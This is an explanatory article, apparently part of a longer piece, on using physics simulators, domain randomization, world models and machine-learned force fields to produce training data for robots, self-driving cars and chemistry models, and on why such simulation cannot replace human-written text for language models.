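Data collection has already sped up. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours in 2025. *Physical AI* cites a non-peer-reviewed blog post in which the startup Generalist AI claims over 270,000 hours. An Nvidia researcher quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to turn the data problem in robotics into a compute problem* spoke of a few million hours for models such as GR00T, which controls humanoid robots. That figure is hard to reconcile with *GR00T N1* (2025), Nvidia's paper on the first version, which lists only 88 hours of the company's own teleoperated recordings alongside public collections.

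Roboticists disagree about whether robots mainly need more data. Goldberg moderated a debate on the question in Atlanta in May 2025, and Science Robotics published it as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data. Rus said that the assumptions behind physical models fail outside controlled settings. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. With more training data, it began to recover from mistakes without being programmed to.

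On the other side, Aude Billard argued that real data is scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly, so systems built by adding data blindly would be brittle. Leslie Kaelbling warned of systems that "work, until they suddenly don't". Tedrake's apple example is good evidence that more data makes a robot more robust within a task, but the critics worried about situations unlike the training data, much as Marcus did in 2018.

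Goldberg himself expects the data-driven approach to win eventually. In the meantime, he wants companies to combine it with conventional engineering, put robots to work and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages, but that data covers only one kind of work. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a robotics blog post, is more hopeful because equipment has become cheap. A mobile kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single arm used to. But the post also predicts that human demonstrations will eventually run out and that robots will learn from their own attempts.

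### How a simulator makes training data

Suppose a developer wants a robot to move a cup from a plate to a table. The developer builds the scene from 3D models of the robot, cup, plate and table, and gives each object a mass and a surface friction. A *physics engine* then advances the scene in steps of a few milliseconds or less. At each step it adds up the forces from motors, gravity and contact, and uses Newton's laws to update every object's speed and position. Another program, the renderer, draws what the robot's cameras would see.

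The simulator stores the exact position of the cup and the angle of every joint, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand. The developer repeats the scene with other cups, positions and lighting, trains a model on the results, and then tests the model on a real robot.

The robot's movements can come from trial and error or from people. For GR00T N1, Nvidia collected a few dozen human demonstrations and used software to generate more from them. The software cut each demonstration into segments involving one object each, such as reaching for a cucumber. When the software moved the cucumber, it shifted the segment by the same amount, so that the hand approached from the same angle. It then joined the segments with smooth movements, replayed the sequence in the physics engine and kept it only if the robot completed the task.

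In 11 hours this produced 780,000 demonstrations averaging 30 seconds each, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human work. They contain much less variety than 6,500 hours of people doing housework would. Of these, 540,000 consisted of moving an object from one container or surface to another, with 10,000 demonstrations for each of 54 combinations.

### Friction, mass and the reality gap

The *reality gap* is the difference between a simulator and the real world that makes systems trained in the simulator fail in the real world. Goldberg attributes it mainly to physical contact. When a gripper touches an object, both deform slightly, and the friction depends on surface details too small to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

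A simple example is a robot that squeezes a box between two fingers and lifts it. The box stays in place if friction at the fingers can support its weight:

2μF ≥ mg

Here F is the force from each finger, μ the friction coefficient, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. If every simulated box has a mass of 0.5 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger must press with 4.9 newtons. The robot might learn to use 5.4 newtons, a margin of 10%. But if the real box has a mass of 0.55 kg and a coefficient of 0.4, each finger must press with 6.7 newtons, so the robot drops it.

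*Domain randomization* means randomly changing simulator values, such as mass and friction, during training. Before each attempt, the developer might draw a mass between 0.4 and 0.6 kg and a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Mass (kg) | Friction coefficient | Force needed from each finger (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 8.2 |
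| 0.6 | 0.3 | 9.8 |

If all values in these ranges are equally likely, a grip of 5.4 newtons holds the box in only 61% of attempts, so training produces a firmer one. A fixed grip of 9.8 newtons always holds the box but might crush a carton of eggs. A controller that remembers the last few moments can do better by starting gently and squeezing harder when the box begins to slip. Developers use the same method for appearance, varying colours, textures and lighting so that the robot does not depend on any of them.

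Another remedy, *system identification*, fits the simulator to measurements. The developer weighs the box, then places it on a board covered with the same rubber as the fingers and tilts the board until the box slides. The friction coefficient is the tangent of the angle at which the box starts to slide, so an angle of 22 degrees gives 0.40. These measurements are easy to make for one box but harder to make for everything in a kitchen.

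Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained the controller for OpenAI's robot hand entirely in simulation, using a program that randomized the simulated conditions and made them steadily more varied and difficult. Controllers with a memory showed signs of adapting during a test to the conditions they met. The simulated practice totaled roughly 13,000 years, yet the hand solved the hardest scrambles in only about a fifth of its attempts. A conventional program chose which faces to turn, so nearly all the practice was in turning them without dropping the cube. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the company could make faster progress in fields where data was plentiful.

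### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Since then, many researchers have trained robots on both kinds of data at once, which makes an accurate simulator less important. They minimise a weighted loss:

L = α × L(simulated) + (1 − α) × L(real)

The weight α is the chance that each training example comes from the simulator. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this mix of simulated and real data on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid, using only 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. The simulated data came from existing collections of other tasks and from "digital cousins", scenes that resembled the real task without copying it exactly.

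| Training data | Average success on the real robots |
|---|---|
| Real only | 45.3% |
| Real and existing simulations | 76.8% |
| Real and digital cousins | 81.1% |
| All three | 83.2% |

One task inflates the average gain. The arm closed a cabinet door in 10% of trials when trained on real data alone, and in 100% when trained on any of the mixtures of real and simulated data. Without that task, the average rises from 52.4% to 79.8%, a gain of 27 percentage points instead of 38, which is still large.

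In one task, picking up a cup, the humanoid did best with α at 99%, and its success rate fell from 95% to 60% when the researchers raised α further. The task had 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones, a simulated share of 98%, so the best mixture was close to simply pooling the data. With α at 50%, the model would have trained on each real demonstration 50 times as often as on each simulated one, and it might have memorised the real ones. *HyperSim* (2026) also sets α slightly below 1 when simulated data far outnumbers real data.

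The simulated cameras also had to be in roughly the right place. When Maddukuri and colleagues used the default camera view, success on the cup task fell from 95% to 70%.

Adding more simulated data has had mixed results. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), increasing the ratio of simulated to real data from 1:1 to 5:1 raised one model's success rate on a hard task from 50% to 70%. An older type of model never succeeded on the two hardest tasks at any ratio. For *Zero-HLM* (2026), researchers added simulated demonstrations to 100 real ones for each of three humanoid tasks. The robot succeeded in 28 of 60 trials with 400 added and 32 of 60 with 800 added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On one of the tasks, both mixtures did worse than 800 simulated demonstrations alone. The researchers suspect that simulated and real images still looked too different to combine well.

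Nvidia is the most enthusiastic about simulated data. It claims in *Building a Synthetic Motion Generation Pipeline for Humanoid Robot Learning* that adding synthetic data improved GR00T N1's performance by 40% over real data alone. Nvidia sells the chips and promotes the software used to run these simulations, so independent comparisons are more useful.

In *DemoFoundry*, a physics engine produces the movements and a video model makes the pictures look real. *DREAM* (2026) instead reconstructs a simulated scene from about a minute of recording made where the robot will work. Both test π0.5, a large robot model, and *DREAM* also tests a smaller one, SmolVLA. The table gives success on real robots, with the number of demonstrations per task in brackets.

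| Study and task | Model | Generated data | Teleoperated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DemoFoundry*, three tasks | π0.5 | 60.0% (50) | 62.2% (50) |
| *DemoFoundry*, three tasks | π0.5 | 85.6% (200) | 62.2% (50) |
| *DREAM*, block into bowl | SmolVLA | 80.0% (up to 1,000) | 73.3% (100) |
| *DREAM*, packing fruit | π0.5 | 86.7% (up to 1,000) | 80.0% (100) |
| *DREAM*, packing fruit | SmolVLA | 6.7% (up to 1,000) | 26.7% (100) |

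In *DemoFoundry*, a generated demonstration was about as useful as a human one, and the advantage came from being able to make more of them. The last row shows that this doesn't work for every model. Generation is also wasteful, since only about a third of *DREAM*'s simulated attempts passed its checks for success and plausibility.

Extra demonstrations stop helping if the scenes stay the same. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) trained robots to stack cups in a fixed set of simulated scenes, and success levelled off as demonstrations were added. When the number of scenes rose from 10 to 1,000 with demonstrations held at 1,000, the robots did steadily better in unfamiliar scenes. *Physical AI* describes a similar pattern in real data from a 2025 study, where new environments and objects kept helping after extra demonstrations had stopped helping. Simulators are useful because changing a virtual kitchen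 takes much less work than finding another real one.

### Driving

Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses simulation on a much larger scale. Its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and the company has simulated tens of billions more, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

The simplest method replays a recording from a real drive. But if the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the car behind it still moves as recorded and may drive through it. Waymo therefore uses *closed-loop* simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the simulated car. This allows reinforcement learning, because the car's actions affect what happens next. A separate AI system looks for bad driving in both real and simulated trips, so that the driving system does not evaluate its own performance.

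Simulation is especially useful for rare events. An event that happens once in ten million miles would have occurred only about 20 times in Waymo's 200 million, but engineers can simulate it thousands of times with different speeds, weather and road layouts. They still need real driving to find out how often the event happens and how people usually react.

Waymo's service is good evidence that a company can use simulation in a safety-critical product, but it doesn't show how much simulation contributes. The cars also have lidar (laser range-finding), radar, detailed maps and a separate system that checks each planned path. Waymo also has far more real data than most robot developers. Its 200 million miles equal about 900 years of nonstop driving at an average of 25 miles an hour.

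### Simulators that learn from video

A physics engine follows rules that people wrote, whereas a *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen next, usually as video. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates scenes that a user can move around in, and Nvidia's Cosmos models generate video for training robots and cars. Waymo (2026) announced a world model based on Genie 3 in February. Waymo's engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the traffic or change the route of a recorded drive, and the model produces matching camera and lidar data. The company's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant in the road.

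World models can show things that engineers would struggle to program, such as liquid spilling, but they need a lot of recorded data. Nvidia trained Cosmos on footage that included 2 million hours of driving, robots, drones and synthetic scenes. That is about 230 years of video, while Goldberg estimates that YouTube has 35,000 years. But video rarely records the forces involved. For example, a clip of someone lifting a closed box seldom shows how heavy the box is. Goldberg also thinks researchers will not be able to recover precise finger movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future.

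Generated video lacks this information too. Nvidia trained video models on its 88 hours of real GR00T recordings and generated 827 hours of new video from them. It used a language model to check eight frames from each clip and reject clips that did not follow the instruction. Another network then estimated the movements that would have produced each clip, which a physics engine would have supplied exactly. Generating the video took about 105,000 hours of chip time, compared with roughly 50,000 hours on faster chips to pretrain GR00T N1 itself. Nvidia still considers this quicker than teleoperation. Nvidia's *Enhance Robot Learning with Synthetic Trajectory Data Generated by World Foundation Models* says that generated data let the company develop the next version in 36 hours instead of nearly three months.

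World models can also generate video with false physics. A cup might pass through a table or change shape when a hand covers it, and a robot trained on the clip would learn these errors. Nvidia acknowledges that world models "hallucinate" and recommends combining Cosmos with a physics engine, which can set the positions and movements of objects while Cosmos supplies their appearance. Waymo says long simulations are harder to keep stable, though a more efficient version of its model can run longer scenes. Waymo's announcement includes no benchmark results or independent evaluation of the model.

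The best evidence for learned simulators comes from smaller tests. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), one robot-learning method scored 87.9% when trained entirely on a world model's data and 90.3% with the same amount of real data. Another did slightly better with the simulated data. But π0.5, the most capable of the three, rose from 73.1% to 88.8% as real data replaced simulated data.

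### Calculated molecules

Chemists have an advantage over robot developers because they know the equations that govern molecules. Solving those equations exactly is impractical for all but the smallest molecules, so chemists use approximations such as *density functional theory*. Even these are slow. Their computing time typically grows with about the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms makes a calculation take about eight times as long.

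A *machine-learned force field* is a neural network that predicts a simulation's results much faster than the simulation can compute them. It takes the type and position of every atom in a molecule and predicts the molecule's energy and the force on each atom, which shows where the atom would move next. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained such networks on 34 million examples from a collection of 100 million. The training set had about 920 million tokens, counting each atom as one token.

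The force fields' error fell as a power law in data, model size and computing, much as loss does for language models. Text has an unavoidable loss, E in the scaling law, but for force fields the fitted value was about zero. This makes sense because the same arrangement of atoms always gives the same answer. Anyone who needs more data can run more calculations, so the supply is limited by computing rather than by what people have recorded.

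Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also found that built-in knowledge of physics helped more as they used more computing power. Rotating a molecule does not change its energy, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Networks designed to follow this rule improved faster with added computing power than networks that had to learn it from examples. Frank Park of Seoul National University had argued in the robotics debate for building in principles from physics. This result supports his argument, at least for molecules.

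Force fields have a reality gap too, though usually a smaller one than robots have. A network that perfectly reproduces the approximate calculations also reproduces their errors, so chemists still have to compare its predictions with experiments.

### Why this does not solve the shortage of text

Simulation works best where developers can write down the relevant rules or have recorded many examples. Goldberg says it works well for robots that walk or fly, perhaps because their movements depend largely on their own bodies, which engineers can weigh and measure. Simulation is much less reliable for handling objects, especially when small errors in friction matter. Maddukuri and colleagues add that liquids and soft objects remain hard to simulate accurately.

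Human behaviour is even harder to simulate. Newton's laws determine how far a car slides on ice, but not whether its driver will let someone merge. Waymo can learn from its recordings how drivers usually behave, and traffic law and the shape of the road limit what they are likely to do. Conversations, novels and court cases have far fewer such limits.

A physics engine cannot replace the text that language models learn from, because no equation gives the next sentence of a history book. A company can invent an office for an AI agent to practise in, but people or language models have to write the emails. A language model that imitates people is itself a learned simulator, trained on human text, which is the data that is running short. Training later models on its output brings back the risk of model collapse.

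Simulators can give language models facts that nobody has written down. A model could propose a molecule or a bridge, have a program calculate the design's properties, and learn from the result. That would improve the model's chemistry or engineering, but not its command of languages with little written text, such as Luxembourgish.
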